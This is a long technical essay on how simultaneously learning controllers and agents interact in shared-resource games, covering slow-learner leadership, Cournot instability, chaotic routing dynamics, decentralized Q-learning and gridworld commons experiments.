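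A small example shows the threshold. A slow player chooses x to minimise −1.5x² + 2xy − 0.5y², while a fast player chooses y to maximise it. The fast player's best response is y = 2x, which leaves the slow player with 0.5x², so the slow player should choose 0. If both follow their own gradients in small steps, x changes at the rate 3x − 2y and y at the rate τ(2x − y), where τ is the fast player's learning rate divided by the slow player's. The players settle at zero only if τ is above 3, and at τ = 2 they spiral outwards.

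A controller that learns twice as fast as its rival can produce different behaviour from one that learns four times as fast. The speed ratios at which behaviour changes depend on the game, and competition for a shared resource is rarely zero-sum. The two-user game is not zero-sum, since the users' combined earnings range from 0 to 36 depending on how much they draw.

### Departing from standard learning

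A player facing a learner may do better by not using a standard learning rule. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, considers two-player games with finitely many actions and treats the choice of algorithm as a game itself. It starts with learners that have no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight they could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. Against such a learner, a player can do no better in the long run than to keep playing its Stackelberg strategy, which earns it the leader's payoff.

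Brown and colleagues ask when neither of two such learners would earn significantly more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. In almost all games, this requires a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which neither player randomizes. A pure equilibrium is not always enough, since the two-user game has one at 4 and 4, but a user who holds 6 against a learner still gains 2.

Some common learners, called "mean-based", are easier to exploit. They favour the actions that have done best on average so far. In some games, an opponent that varies its behaviour in the right way over time can earn significantly more against them than the Stackelberg payoff. A frozen controller that holds one setting cannot do this, so the best opponent for such a learner in those games uses neither a standard learning rule nor a constant action.

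A would-be leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to infer them from the learner's reactions, so finding the right strategy can take a very long time. Brown and colleagues give a family of games in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a learner with no swap regret. A controller whose owner changes it four times a year gets four trials a year, so even a polynomial number of rounds could take longer than the equipment lasts.

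### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied the same question in mutualisms, which are partnerships between species that benefit both. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which species such as hosts and parasites have to evolve quickly just to keep up with each other.

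*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the original model. Members of each species are either generous or selfish, and both partners receive a benefit of 2 if at least one is generous. Providing the benefit takes 1 unit of payoff, which two generous partners split, leaving them with 1.5 each. A generous individual with a selfish partner gets 1 while the partner gets 2, and two selfish partners get nothing. Each individual therefore does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's behavior.

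The choice between holding 6 and adapting in the two-user game has the same structure. If both users adapt, each earns 16. If one holds 6 and the other adapts, the one who holds earns 18 and the other earns 9. If both hold 6, both earn nothing.

In the evolutionary model, a strategy spreads within a species in proportion to its advantage over the species' average, multiplied by that species' evolutionary rate. Generosity is the better strategy only when fewer than two-thirds of the other species' members are generous. In each of the two stable outcomes, one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous.

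If both species start below two-thirds generous, both evolve towards generosity, but the faster one gets there sooner and the slower one can then turn selfish and exploit it. These cases, which favour the slower species, make up 4/9 of all starting points. If both start above two-thirds, which happens in 1/9 of cases, both evolve towards selfishness and the faster species wins. In the remaining 4/9, one species starts above two-thirds and the other below, and the more selfish one wins whatever the speeds. The slower species is the more selfish one in half of these, so an extremely slow species would win from 4/9 + 2/9, or two-thirds, of all starting points. In Gokhale and Traulsen's simulations, a species that evolves eight times more slowly than its partner also wins from most starting points.

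This argument depends mostly on the two-thirds figure, which is easy to change. Gokhale and Traulsen increase the number of interacting individuals from 2 to 20 and let any one generous member provide the benefit. Generosity is then the better strategy only when about 6% or fewer of the other species are generous. From nearly every starting point, both species now evolve toward selfishness, and the faster one wins. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) uses one half as the dividing line in a symmetric game. The slower species has the advantage if the balance point is above one half, and the faster species if it is below.

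Other changes can reverse the result too:

- A collective reward for generosity, if it is large enough, can turn a game that favours the faster species into one that favours the slower, as Gao and colleagues found.
- Unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage in either direction, and the one-half rule then no longer applies.
- If the species need different numbers of generous members to produce any benefit, the populations can cycle without settling on a division, even at equal speeds.
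- If the relationship is antagonistic, fast evolution may always help. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* cites modelling with that result, although its own numerical examples show that either species can be ahead.

The share of starting points is also a weak guide to any particular case, because real starting points aren't drawn at random. Controllers that engineers tuned in isolation start out demanding too much, and slowness helps from such starting points.

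A slow party can gain even more by committing to a rule instead of an action. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2003) models a slow host and a fast-adapting symbiont that each choose how much help to give. Giving full help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so full cooperation earns each of them 3. The host's rule sets its help according to the symbiont's. The symbiont gains by giving more as long as the host returns more than a quarter of each extra unit, so the host's best rule is to return barely more than a quarter. The symbiont then learns to help fully and earns almost nothing, while the host earns about 3.75.

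The copying rule on the feeder sustained equal turns between buildings A and B. Frean and Abraham's result suggests that a less generous frozen rule could have kept B cooperating while leaving it little better off than if neither cooperated. But this works only if the host can respond to each partner separately. When Frean and Abraham made hosts respond to the average help from all their symbionts, cooperation collapsed on both sides. A controller that measures only the feeder's voltage has much the same problem if many buildings share the line, because it can't identify which ones held back.

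### Where infrastructure may not fit

These results come from proofs and simulations, although experimenters have also tested the leadership prediction with people playing against an adapting machine. Most of the models have two players, fixed payoffs, and responses that the other player can observe.

If a third user joins the same game, a leader that holds at 6 earns 12 once the two learning users settle at 2 each. At the three-user Nash equilibrium, each user earns 9. The leader's advantage depends on the others settling, which is less certain when many learn at once. Only one of the three can lead, because two users frozen at 6 reduce the value of the supply to zero even if the third draws nothing.

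Changing payoffs cause more trouble because the gains from leading are small. User 1 gains only 0.5 by moving from 5 to 6. If the 12 in the formula drops to 11.5 in the same week, perhaps because of the weather, user 1's earnings fall from 17.5 to 16.5. It would conclude that moving to 6 was a mistake, although 6 is still better than 5 at 11.5. Waiting longer between changes gives the rival more time to settle but makes it more likely that the weather will change in the meantime.

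A frozen leader avoids this confusion but faces a different risk. If the 12 falls to 8 in a dry year, a controller frozen at 6 earns 6, less than the 7.1 each user would earn at the new Nash equilibrium. If the 12 falls below 6, the frozen controller loses money on every unit even when its rival draws nothing.

A learning leader also needs to detect when its rival has settled. Zrnic and colleagues point out that large technology companies already run systems that detect shifts in user behaviour. A water utility may have no comparable data on its neighbour's pumps. Without such data, a slow controller can't determine whether a week of poor results came from its own new setting or from a rival that was still adjusting to it.

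## Models of updating together, in turn or in batches

A slow learner can end up leading a fast one, but many controllers face rivals that update about as often as they do, sometimes because they all run the same vendor's software. The outcome then depends on whether they update at the same time and on how far each update moves the policy.

### Four users who retrain together

Suppose four users share the supply from the two-user game, so a unit is worth 12 minus the total draw. Each user's best response is to draw (12 − the other three users' total)/2. At the Nash equilibrium, each draws 2.4 and earns 5.76.

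All four users start by drawing 2 units. At the end of every quarter, each user's engineers compute the best response to last quarter's logs and install it. In the first logs, the other three draw 6 in total, so everyone moves to 3. Each team expected a unit to be worth 3, because it assumed that only its own draw would change. But the total rises to 12, so a unit is worth nothing. In the next logs, the others draw 9, so everyone cuts to 1.5. The next two draws are 3.75 and 0.375, each further from 2.4 than the last.

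If all n users draw e more than the equilibrium amount, each responds to the others' combined excess of (n − 1)e by next drawing half that much below the equilibrium. The error is therefore multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each period. With two users the multiplier is −1/2, and their draws converge on 4 (2, 5, 3.5, 4.25 and so on). With three it is −1, and the draws alternate between 2 and 4 for ever. With four it is −1.5, and the draws diverge.

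Starting the four users from different draws doesn't stop their swings from getting wider. The gap between any two users halves every quarter, so they become more alike as the swings grow.

The swings stop growing only because no user can draw less than zero. After drawing 0.375, each user draws about 5.4, then 0, and from then on alternates between 6 and 0. Each user's best response to an idle quarter is to draw 6, and all four respond to the same one.

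Theocharis published the instability result in 1960, for firms that choose how much to sell. According to Puu (2006), Palander had made the same argument 20 years earlier, and both considered only small departures from the equilibrium. The result also assumes linear demand and constant marginal costs. If extra units become less useful to the user who draws them, as when a building is already cold, users react less strongly. For example, subtracting q² from the earnings of each user who draws q units changes the best response to (12 − the others' total)/4. The multiplier for four users is then −3/4, so they settle.

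### Updating in turn and in batches

In the original game, four users also settle if they retrain one after another, each on data that includes the previous user's change. If each starts at 2, the first round moves them to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and the second to about 2.56, 2.53, 2.39 and 2.26.

A single number, P, explains the difference. P is 12 times the total draw, minus the sum of the squares of the users' draws, minus the sum of the products of each pair of draws. If one user changes its draw while the others keep theirs, P changes by exactly as much as that user's earnings. Every solo best response therefore raises P, which has a single peak of 57.6 at the equilibrium. The first user's move raises P from 56 to 57. When all four users make that move at once, each expects to gain 1, but P falls to 54. Game theorists call a game with such a number a potential game.

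Updates in batches fall between these two cases. Two users who update at the same time still raise P, so any number of users will settle if they update in pairs, one pair after another. With larger batches, settling depends on users outside the batch adjusting too. Suppose three users share a vendor and update together, and the fourth retrains before the three next collect their data. The three move to 3 and the fourth cuts to 1.5. The three then go to 2.25 and the fourth to about 2.6, and all four soon approach 2.4.

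More generally, suppose m users update as one batch and k others settle between the batch's updates. The group is stable if m is less than 3(k + 1). Adding one independent user raises the largest stable batch from two to five. A very large batch needs roughly one independent user for every three members, which is hard to meet if a vendor updates hundreds of thousands of devices in a day.

### Moving part of the way

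Users who retrain together can also settle by moving only a fraction s of the way to their best response. The multiplier becomes 1 − s(n + 1)/2. The error shrinks only if this lies between −1 and 1, so s must be below 4/(n + 1), or 0.8 for four users.

| Share of the way moved | Multiplier with four users | Most users that settle |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −1.5 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | −0.875 | 4 |
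| Half | −0.25 | 6 |
| A quarter | 0.375 | 14 |
| A tenth | 0.75 | 38 |

A step that is safe for a few users can be too large for many, so an engineer who tests a retraining procedure with five controllers learns little about how fifty will behave.

### Learning to choose between two routes

The same problem appears when many users gradually change how often they choose each option. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population that repeatedly chooses between two routes, which could equally be two charging sites. A share x of the total demand N takes route 1, at a cost of αNx to each user. Route 2 costs each user βN(1 − x), with α + β = 1. The costs are equal when x = β (also written b in the paper). This is the Nash equilibrium, and in this game it also gives the lowest total cost.

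The users learn by a common method known as multiplicative weights. After each round, they multiply the probability of choosing each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The learning rate ε is between 0 and 1. The odds of taking route 1 change as follows:

x′/(1 − x′) = [x/(1 − x)] · exp(−a(x − b)), where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

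The population size matters because the difference between the two costs is N(x − b). If demand doubles, the same imbalance produces twice the cost difference and everyone reacts twice as strongly, so a step can be large even when the learning rate is small.

Near the equilibrium, the error is multiplied by 1 − ab(1 − b) each round. The equilibrium is stable up to a = 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 when b is one half. If ln(1/(1 − ε)) is 0.01, a demand of 700 makes a equal to 7, and the users settle. A demand of 1,000 makes a equal to 10 and the multiplier −1.5, the same as for the four users of the shared supply. If 60% of these users start on route 1, the share on route 1 goes to about 36%, then 70%, then 24%, and ends up alternating between 14.5% and 85.5%.

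If the equilibrium is not an even split, raising a produces more complicated behaviour. With b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a reaches about 9.5, and raising a further produces a two-round cycle, then a four-round cycle, and eventually chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any uneven equilibrium split, a large enough a produces cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. Overreaction pushes similar splits apart, and because the share must stay between 0 and 1, the paths keep folding back over the same range. If the equilibrium is an even split, the two overshoots mirror each other, and almost every path ends in a two-round cycle.

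### Why the averages can still look right

In all of these cases, the average share on route 1 still converges to b. Each round changes the log-odds by −a times the error, x − b, so the total change over T rounds is −a times the sum of the errors. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the log-odds stay within a fixed range. The sum of the errors is therefore bounded too, and the average error, which is that sum divided by T, approaches zero as T grows.

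Swings in the share raise the average cost even when they cancel out over time. The average total cost, divided by the lowest possible cost, is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)), where V is the variance of the share. In the cycle at a = 10, the average split is even, but costs are about 50% above the minimum. As a increases further, costs approach twice the minimum. A network planner who looked only at monthly average flows would miss this extra cost.

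This property depends on the learning rule. The four users who alternate between 6 and 0 draw 3 on average instead of 2.4, because each best-responds only to the last period and keeps no running total of past errors.

### Small changes to the learning rule

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions of the rule that are almost identical when ε is small. The first multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, as above, and the second multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. With two users, two identical routes and ε extremely close to 1, the first version falls into a two-round cycle from infinitely many starting points, while the second converges. Near the even split, the first version's multiplier is −1.5 and the second's is almost 0.

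Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the second version converges in every congestion game, meaning any game where the cost of a resource depends on how many use it. Users may have different learning rates. The only restriction is that 1 − ε × cost must stay positive, so the learning rate ε has to be smaller when the largest possible cost is higher. If it is small enough, all users can update at the same time and still converge.

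Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, find similar instability in a wider family of rules, which choose the split that minimizes accumulated past costs plus a penalty on extreme splits. With some penalties, the same game at the same settings has both a stable equilibrium and chaos. Such a system would recover from a small disturbance, but a larger one, such as a route closure, could leave it in chaos even after the route reopened.

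The rule's memory also matters. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) have the users also learn about a small risk of severe disruption on route 1, which they perceive as rising with traffic. Each round, the users' shared belief about this risk moves a fraction k of the way towards the latest signal. The cost they assign to route 1 includes this belief multiplied by a large constant.

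A belief that adjusts quickly can make the equilibrium more stable. In Metaxas and Sapsis's main example, b is 0.3 and the perceived risk lowers the equilibrium share to about 20%. If the belief were frozen at its equilibrium value, the equilibrium would be stable only up to a ≈ 12.7. With k = 0.865, their stability condition puts the limit at about 18.4. This seems to be because the belief rises one round after route 1 was crowded, just as users are about to rush back, and keeps some of them away.

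This holds only for small disturbances. At a = 14.02, a three-round cycle already exists alongside the stable equilibrium, and by about 15.5 there is also chaos. Where the users start determines which of these they reach. The long-run averages approach the equilibrium in every case, but the total cost is lowest when the users settle there. Metaxas and Sapsis found the cycles and chaos numerically, mostly for one set of risk parameters, so the thresholds would differ for other sets.

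### Holding policies fixed while learning

Agents can also hold their policies fixed long enough to learn what works against everyone else's current policies. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) build an algorithm around this idea in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*. Each agent sees the state of the shared system and its own actions and costs. It doesn't see the other agents' actions, and it doesn't need to know that those agents exist.

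If every agent runs ordinary Q-learning and acts on its latest estimates, the agents can oscillate indefinitely. Arslan and Yüksel instead divide time into "exploration phases", and each agent does the following:

1. It starts the phase with a baseline policy, which gives one action for each state.
2. It follows that policy throughout the phase, except that with a small probability ρ it takes a random action.
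3. After every step, it updates its Q-values from the cost it has just paid. The baseline policy does not change.
4. At the end of the phase, it lists all the policies whose Q-values are within a small tolerance δ of the best.
5. If its current policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the policy anyway with probability λ, called inertia, or switches to a random policy from the list.
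6. It resets its Q-values and begins the next phase.

The environment is stationary within each phase, so the usual proof that Q-learning works for a single agent applies. With long enough phases, each agent identifies its best responses with high probability.

Accurate best responses would not be enough by themselves, since they are what makes the four users diverge. Inertia deals with this by sometimes letting one agent move while the others stay put. If all four users want to switch and λ is one half, exactly one of them switches a quarter of the time.

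The guarantee covers weakly acyclic games, in which agents starting from any combination of policies can reach an equilibrium of non-random policies by best-responding one at a time. These games include potential games and teams whose members share the same costs. The four-user game is weakly acyclic if each user chooses from a finite list of draws. The proof also requires that the system can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and that ρ and δ are positive but small. Then long enough phases make the probability of being at an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired.

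That equilibrium may still be poor. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that these algorithms don't guarantee that a team finds its best joint policy. In the four-user game, each user gets 5.76 at the equilibrium but would get 9 if each drew 1.5.

 In the four-user game, the equilibrium pays each user 5.76, while drawing 1.5 each would pay 9.

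### When the phases don't line up

Arslan and Yüksel's agents have to start and end their phases together, and competing companies are unlikely to arrange that. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the requirement. If B changes its policy halfway through A's phase, A's Q-values mix data from B's old and new policies. The original algorithm makes this worse because its learning rate falls during a phase, so early data keeps a lot of weight.

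Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore keep the learning rate constant, which they call persistent learning. At a rate of 0.08, 50 updates remove more than 98% of an estimate's old content. They also require every phase to last between T and RT steps, where R is a fixed ratio. The upper limit prevents some agents from updating so often that they keep disrupting an agent with long phases. If the learning rates are small enough, and T is large enough given those rates and R, the agents are at an equilibrium with high probability at any sufficiently late time.

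They tested this on a game with two agents, two states and two actions, in which simultaneous switching could make the agents cycle through the same policies. Each phase lasted a random 5,000 to 15,000 steps. Across 500 runs, 26.4% of the randomly chosen starting policies were at an equilibrium. This share rose to 62.0% after 10,000 steps and 98.4% after 40,000, by which time each agent had typically had about four chances to change its policy.

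With the hotel's five-minute control step, those phases would last about 17 to 52 days, and 40,000 steps would take more than four months. A real cooling system has far more than two states, so it would probably need longer. Very unequal schedules are also a problem, because the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching an equilibrium within a given number of rounds shrinks exponentially as R grows. An hourly learner facing a quarterly one has an R of nearly 2,200.

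### Whether rare updates help

Rare updates give each learner cleaner data about its rivals, but they also tend to make each change larger. In phased Q-learning, the cleaner data matters most, and inertia keeps the learners from repeatedly making large changes at the same time. In the four-user game, the best response is easy to compute, so waiting longer between updates helps little, and the size of the changes causes problems.

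Suppose the users always train on the last three months of logs. If they all retrain quarterly, only two users can share the supply stably. If they all retrain monthly, each policy responds to the average of the last three settings, and up to six users settle. In general, users who respond to the average of the last k periods settle if there are fewer than 2k + 1 of them. More frequent retraining is better here because old data slows each user's reaction. In unsynchronized Q-learning, old data also misleads the agents.

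One objection is that real retraining is too partial and noisy for any of this to matter. Engineers limit how far a new policy can depart from the old one, some sites skip updates, and different companies use different methods. Much of this does help stability. If each of the four users independently skips half of its retrainings, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium eventually falls by about 30% per period. It grows only if each user carries out more than about 73% of its retrainings.

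Differences in decision rules can also help stability. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes firms that respond to last period's output with firms that follow other rules, and Theocharis's threshold of three becomes a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when decision rules are mixed, adding competitors may make stability easier to achieve. Frozen controllers have a similar effect. If two of the four users never change, the other two have a multiplier of −1/2 and settle.

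Noise is less helpful, because simultaneous updates can amplify it. When the four users make full steps together, a shared error of 0.01 grows to more than 0.5 in ten periods. Even in a stable group, noise has a larger effect when the step size is near the stability limit. If a new error in the demand forecast shifts all four new settings by about 0.1 each period, users who move halfway typically stay within about 0.1 of the equilibrium, while those who move three-quarters of the way stray about twice as far.

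Unequal learning rates don't reliably prevent instability in the routing game either. Metaxas and Sapsis cite work in which complex behaviour persists when users learn at different rates or adjust their rates over time, although forgetting old costs can sometimes prevent chaos. The objection is strongest when skipped updates and errors are independent across sites, but a vendor's release schedule or a shared weather forecast removes much of that independence.

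## Simulations in which every agent learns at once

In the models above, each user chooses a single number or one of two routes. In many simulations, agents must also learn how to move, where to harvest and how to obstruct each other. Researchers usually build these simulations as gridworlds, small two-dimensional maps that agents cross one square at a time. Later simulations followed the pattern of two DeepMind studies from 2017, in which all the agents start by acting at random and learn at the same time throughout the run.

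### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games for two players. In Gathering, players collect apples worth one point each, and an apple reappears a fixed number of steps after someone takes it. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Nobody gains or loses points for the hits themselves, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

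In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing prey. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance scores, and each scores more if both are within that distance. A wolf can also hunt alone for a smaller reward.

Each player learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from an image of the squares around the player. Neither player modelled the other's learning. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000. The same training would take about 380 years at the hotel's five-minute control step, so a controller that needed this much experience would have to get it in a simulator before installation.

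Players fired more when apples came back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate of fire changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

On the feeder, turn-taking between copying rules worked only if the buildings weighted future costs heavily enough. But in Gathering, players that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, probably because aiming takes time and helps only later, once the rival is gone. Larger networks also led to more firing, and Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together, larger networks led to more cooperation.

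### How far back the experience goes

Each network trained on random samples from a store of recent experience, which dropped its oldest entries as new ones arrived. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps, or roughly the last 100 and 1,000 episodes. With the larger store, players fired less often in Gathering and hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

A larger store also changes more slowly. If the rival adopts a new policy, its new behaviour fills the small store after about 100 episodes and the large one after about 1,000. Slower change similarly helped the users who shared a supply, because more of them could settle when each responded to an average over several past periods.

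Leibo and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that a larger store contains more experience of the rival's policy, which helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps the player aim. In Wolfpack, a larger store gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the larger store both held more steps and changed more slowly. Testing a store that kept only every tenth step could separate them, since it would hold 100,000 steps but reach back 1,000 episodes. If players with that store also fired less, the slower change would be the more likely cause. The answer matters to anyone choosing how many months of logs to retrain a controller on.

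### Matches between trained policies

Leibo and colleagues tested whether Gathering is a social dilemma by measuring payoffs for whole policies. They took peaceful policies from runs with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from runs with scarce apples and long removals. They played these policies against each other in every combination, one episode at a time, drawing new pairs until the average scores settled. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the aggressive policy scores more whatever the other player does.

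They don't state whether the agents kept learning during these matches. Learning was probably off, since the payoffs are defined for two given policies. Even if it was on, it would hardly have mattered within a single match, because one episode is 0.0025% of the training.

The results suggest that aggression is a trait of the trained policy and not just a reaction to an aggressive partner. A peaceful player scored less against an aggressive one than it would have by being aggressive too. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player never has them to itself. Similarly, a controller trained on drought data and then frozen might keep crowding out its neighbours in a wet year.

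This evidence is indirect because the payoff tables list scores but not how often each policy fired at its new partner. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a later benchmark, *Melting Pot*, whose main test was play with unfamiliar partners.

### The commons game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a resource that agents can destroy. At each step, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. Agents here also have a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

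A single agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without running out of apples. An agent trained with this method can therefore learn to hold back when it gets the benefit itself.

With a group of agents, training went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", lasted about 900 episodes. The agents wandered around, gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples, and learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful during this phase.

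From about episode 900, in the "tragedy" phase, the agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples couldn't recover. At the worst point, the apples ran out halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random.

The "maturity" phase began at about episode 1,500. The agents learned that removing a competitor benefited them when apples were scarce, and they came to use the beam even when apples were more abundant. The total harvest climbed back to slightly above its original level because agents hit by the beam temporarily couldn't harvest, so fewer of them were taking apples at any one time.

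To test this explanation, Perolat and colleagues trained a group without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their harvest was much less sustainable at the end of training. In another run, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples and collected more than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

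Chance differences in learning speed mattered on some maps. Where walls made a region easy to defend, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally productive. When one region was richer than the others, the rest never caught up. This is the reverse of the models in which the slow learner leads, and the reason is probably that an agent can hold territory by force once it has it. (An appendix also compares "fast" and "slow" players, but it doesn't define the terms, so the comparison can't be used as evidence about learning speed.)

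### Stopping the training in each phase

Suppose engineers had trained a set of controllers this way and frozen them before installation. The installed behaviour would depend on when they stopped.

Engineers who froze the policies at episode 500 would have agents that don't use the beam and leave plenty of apples. Some of that restraint may come from random actions, which the agents took almost all the time at the start of training and less often as it went on. If the engineers switched off the random actions when they froze the policies, the agents might harvest more efficiently and deplete the apples sooner. Perolat and colleagues didn't test this.

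Freezing the agents at episode 1,200 would be worse, because they would strip the map every time and none of them could learn the response that later ended the shortage. Yet continued learning might not help a real resource either. The recovery began only about 600 episodes after the shortage did, and the map reset after every episode. Feeder voltage recovers quickly enough to allow that many failures, but an aquifer may not recover even once. With a five-minute control step, the shortage would begin after about eight and a half years and start to ease nearly six years later.

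Policies frozen at episode 3,000 would sustain the resource through constant conflict. They also couldn't adjust if the owners added more agents or if a hit removed an agent for 10 steps instead of 25. More agents would then be harvesting at once, and the apples might run out again.

Perolat and colleagues also measured how the incentives changed between two of these points. They formed groups with different numbers of taggers (agents that use the beam) and non-taggers, using policies from episode 500 and then from episode 3,000. With the early policies, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the other agents' returns. With the late policies, once there were more than five non-taggers, a further replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. Tagging then gave each agent a higher return whatever the others did, although the group's average return was highest with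 seven non-taggers. If two owners used the same training method but stopped at different times, their agents could therefore create different social dilemmas over the same resource.

### Later versions of the games

Later studies have also found the tragedy, but the recovery looks less general. Harvest, a later version of the commons game, became a standard test, and ordinary learners do badly at it. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), agents with separate networks learned to harvest reasonably well only when given an extra reward for influencing one another. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trained independent agents. Their reward peaked early, and the apples were nearly gone by the end of an episode.

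*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine such games to run on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster. In its open version of Harvest, seven agents that each learned from their own reward reached a return of 67 and left an average of about one apple on the map. When all seven learned from the group's total reward, they reached 420 and left about 24 apples.

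Intermediate rewards show how self-interested the agents could be without depleting the resource. Agents that valued another agent's apple a quarter as much as their own reached only 70, while those that valued it half as much reached 283 and those that valued it three-quarters as much reached 393. All of these agents learned at the same time, so joint learning does not by itself lead to depletion.

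The self-interested agents in Guo and colleagues showed nothing like the 2017 recovery. They reached only 71 even in a version with two closed rooms that an agent could defend with a beam. Several differences from the commons game could explain this: apples grow back two to ten times more slowly, a hit sends its target back to a starting point, and the learning algorithm is different. A frozen policy that conserves a resource through conflict may therefore depend on particular settings.

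In the main runs, one network controlled all seven agents, so every update changed all seven policies at once, much as a vendor's release does. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks in these games and found essentially the same learning curves. All the agents were learning throughout in both setups, so the comparison doesn't cover seven owners who install new versions in different months.

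They also mixed policies from the selfish and group-reward runs. In the open game, one selfish agent was enough to severely reduce everyone else's returns, because it took the last apple in a patch and the patch never recovered. With two closed rooms, it took more than one selfish agent, because a lone agent that emptied one room had to find its way into the other. An owner who installs restrained controllers therefore has little protection if even one neighbour's policy was trained selfishly.

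Newer studies have varied the agents in other ways. The agent types in *Fairness over Equality* (2026) differ in the reward they get per apple or the reach of their beam, and none of the listed types learns faster than the rest. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), some agents take account of how their co-players learn. In a small two-player game about cleaning up pollution, these agents exploited ordinary learners but cooperated with each other. This exploitation works by steering what the other agent learns, so it should fail against a frozen rival, although an agent could still exploit a fixed weakness in that rival's policy.

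### What joint training leaves untested

These designs show which policies emerge when every agent learns at once, but not which parts of the outcome depend on simultaneous learning. The single-agent run in the commons game removed the rivals altogether, so it can't separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of their learning.

A direct test would put one new learner among eleven frozen harvesters from the tragedy phase. The learner would probably over-harvest too, because the others would take any apple it left. If so, the tragedy requires competitors but not co-adaptation. The learner might also learn to use the beam, since removing a harvester leaves it more apples when they are scarce. The run with one armed agent suggests this, but the eleven unarmed agents were also learning in that run.

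The spread of conflict is harder to predict. Once some agents fire, the others have a reason to learn to dodge or fire back, which may require several agents to keep adapting. If owners retrained one agent at a time, each would learn against a stable group, and the tragedy phase might last longer before enough agents were firing to relieve the pressure on the resource.

### Learners with unequal rates

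Gridworld studies that stop, slow or stagger some of the learners are hard to find. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) is closely related, but uses a ring of 64 patches instead of a map. Two populations learn where to stand on the ring. The 448 "cooperators" produce a resource and the 192 "defectors" only consume it, and these roles never change. If φ is the resource level on a patch with n agents, a cooperator there earns 7φ − 1 − n/20 per unit of time and a defector earns 6φ − n/20.

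The last term is the penalty for crowding. Twenty agents lose a total of 10 if they split evenly between two patches, but 20 if they all stand on one. The total amount of resource produced doesn't depend on where the cooperators stand, so gathering in one place leaves the group worse off.

Each agent updated its own table of Q-values over about 80,000 decisions. Zhang and Zhao then froze all the tables and ran the populations again, with only 1% of actions chosen at random. They measured clustering on a scale where about 1 means cooperators are scattered at random. They measured welfare as the sum of all agents' earnings. The results are averages over ten training runs.

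| Who learned | Learning rates (cooperators, defectors) | Clustering | Welfare | Runs with moving bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0.94 | 2,199 | 0 of 10 |
| Defectors only | 0, 0.05 | 0.94 | 2,205 | 0 of 10 |
| Cooperators only | 0.05, 0 | 24.7 | 1,759 | 0 of 10 |
| Both, at equal rates | 0.05, 0.05 | 7.9 | 1,977 | 0 of 10 |
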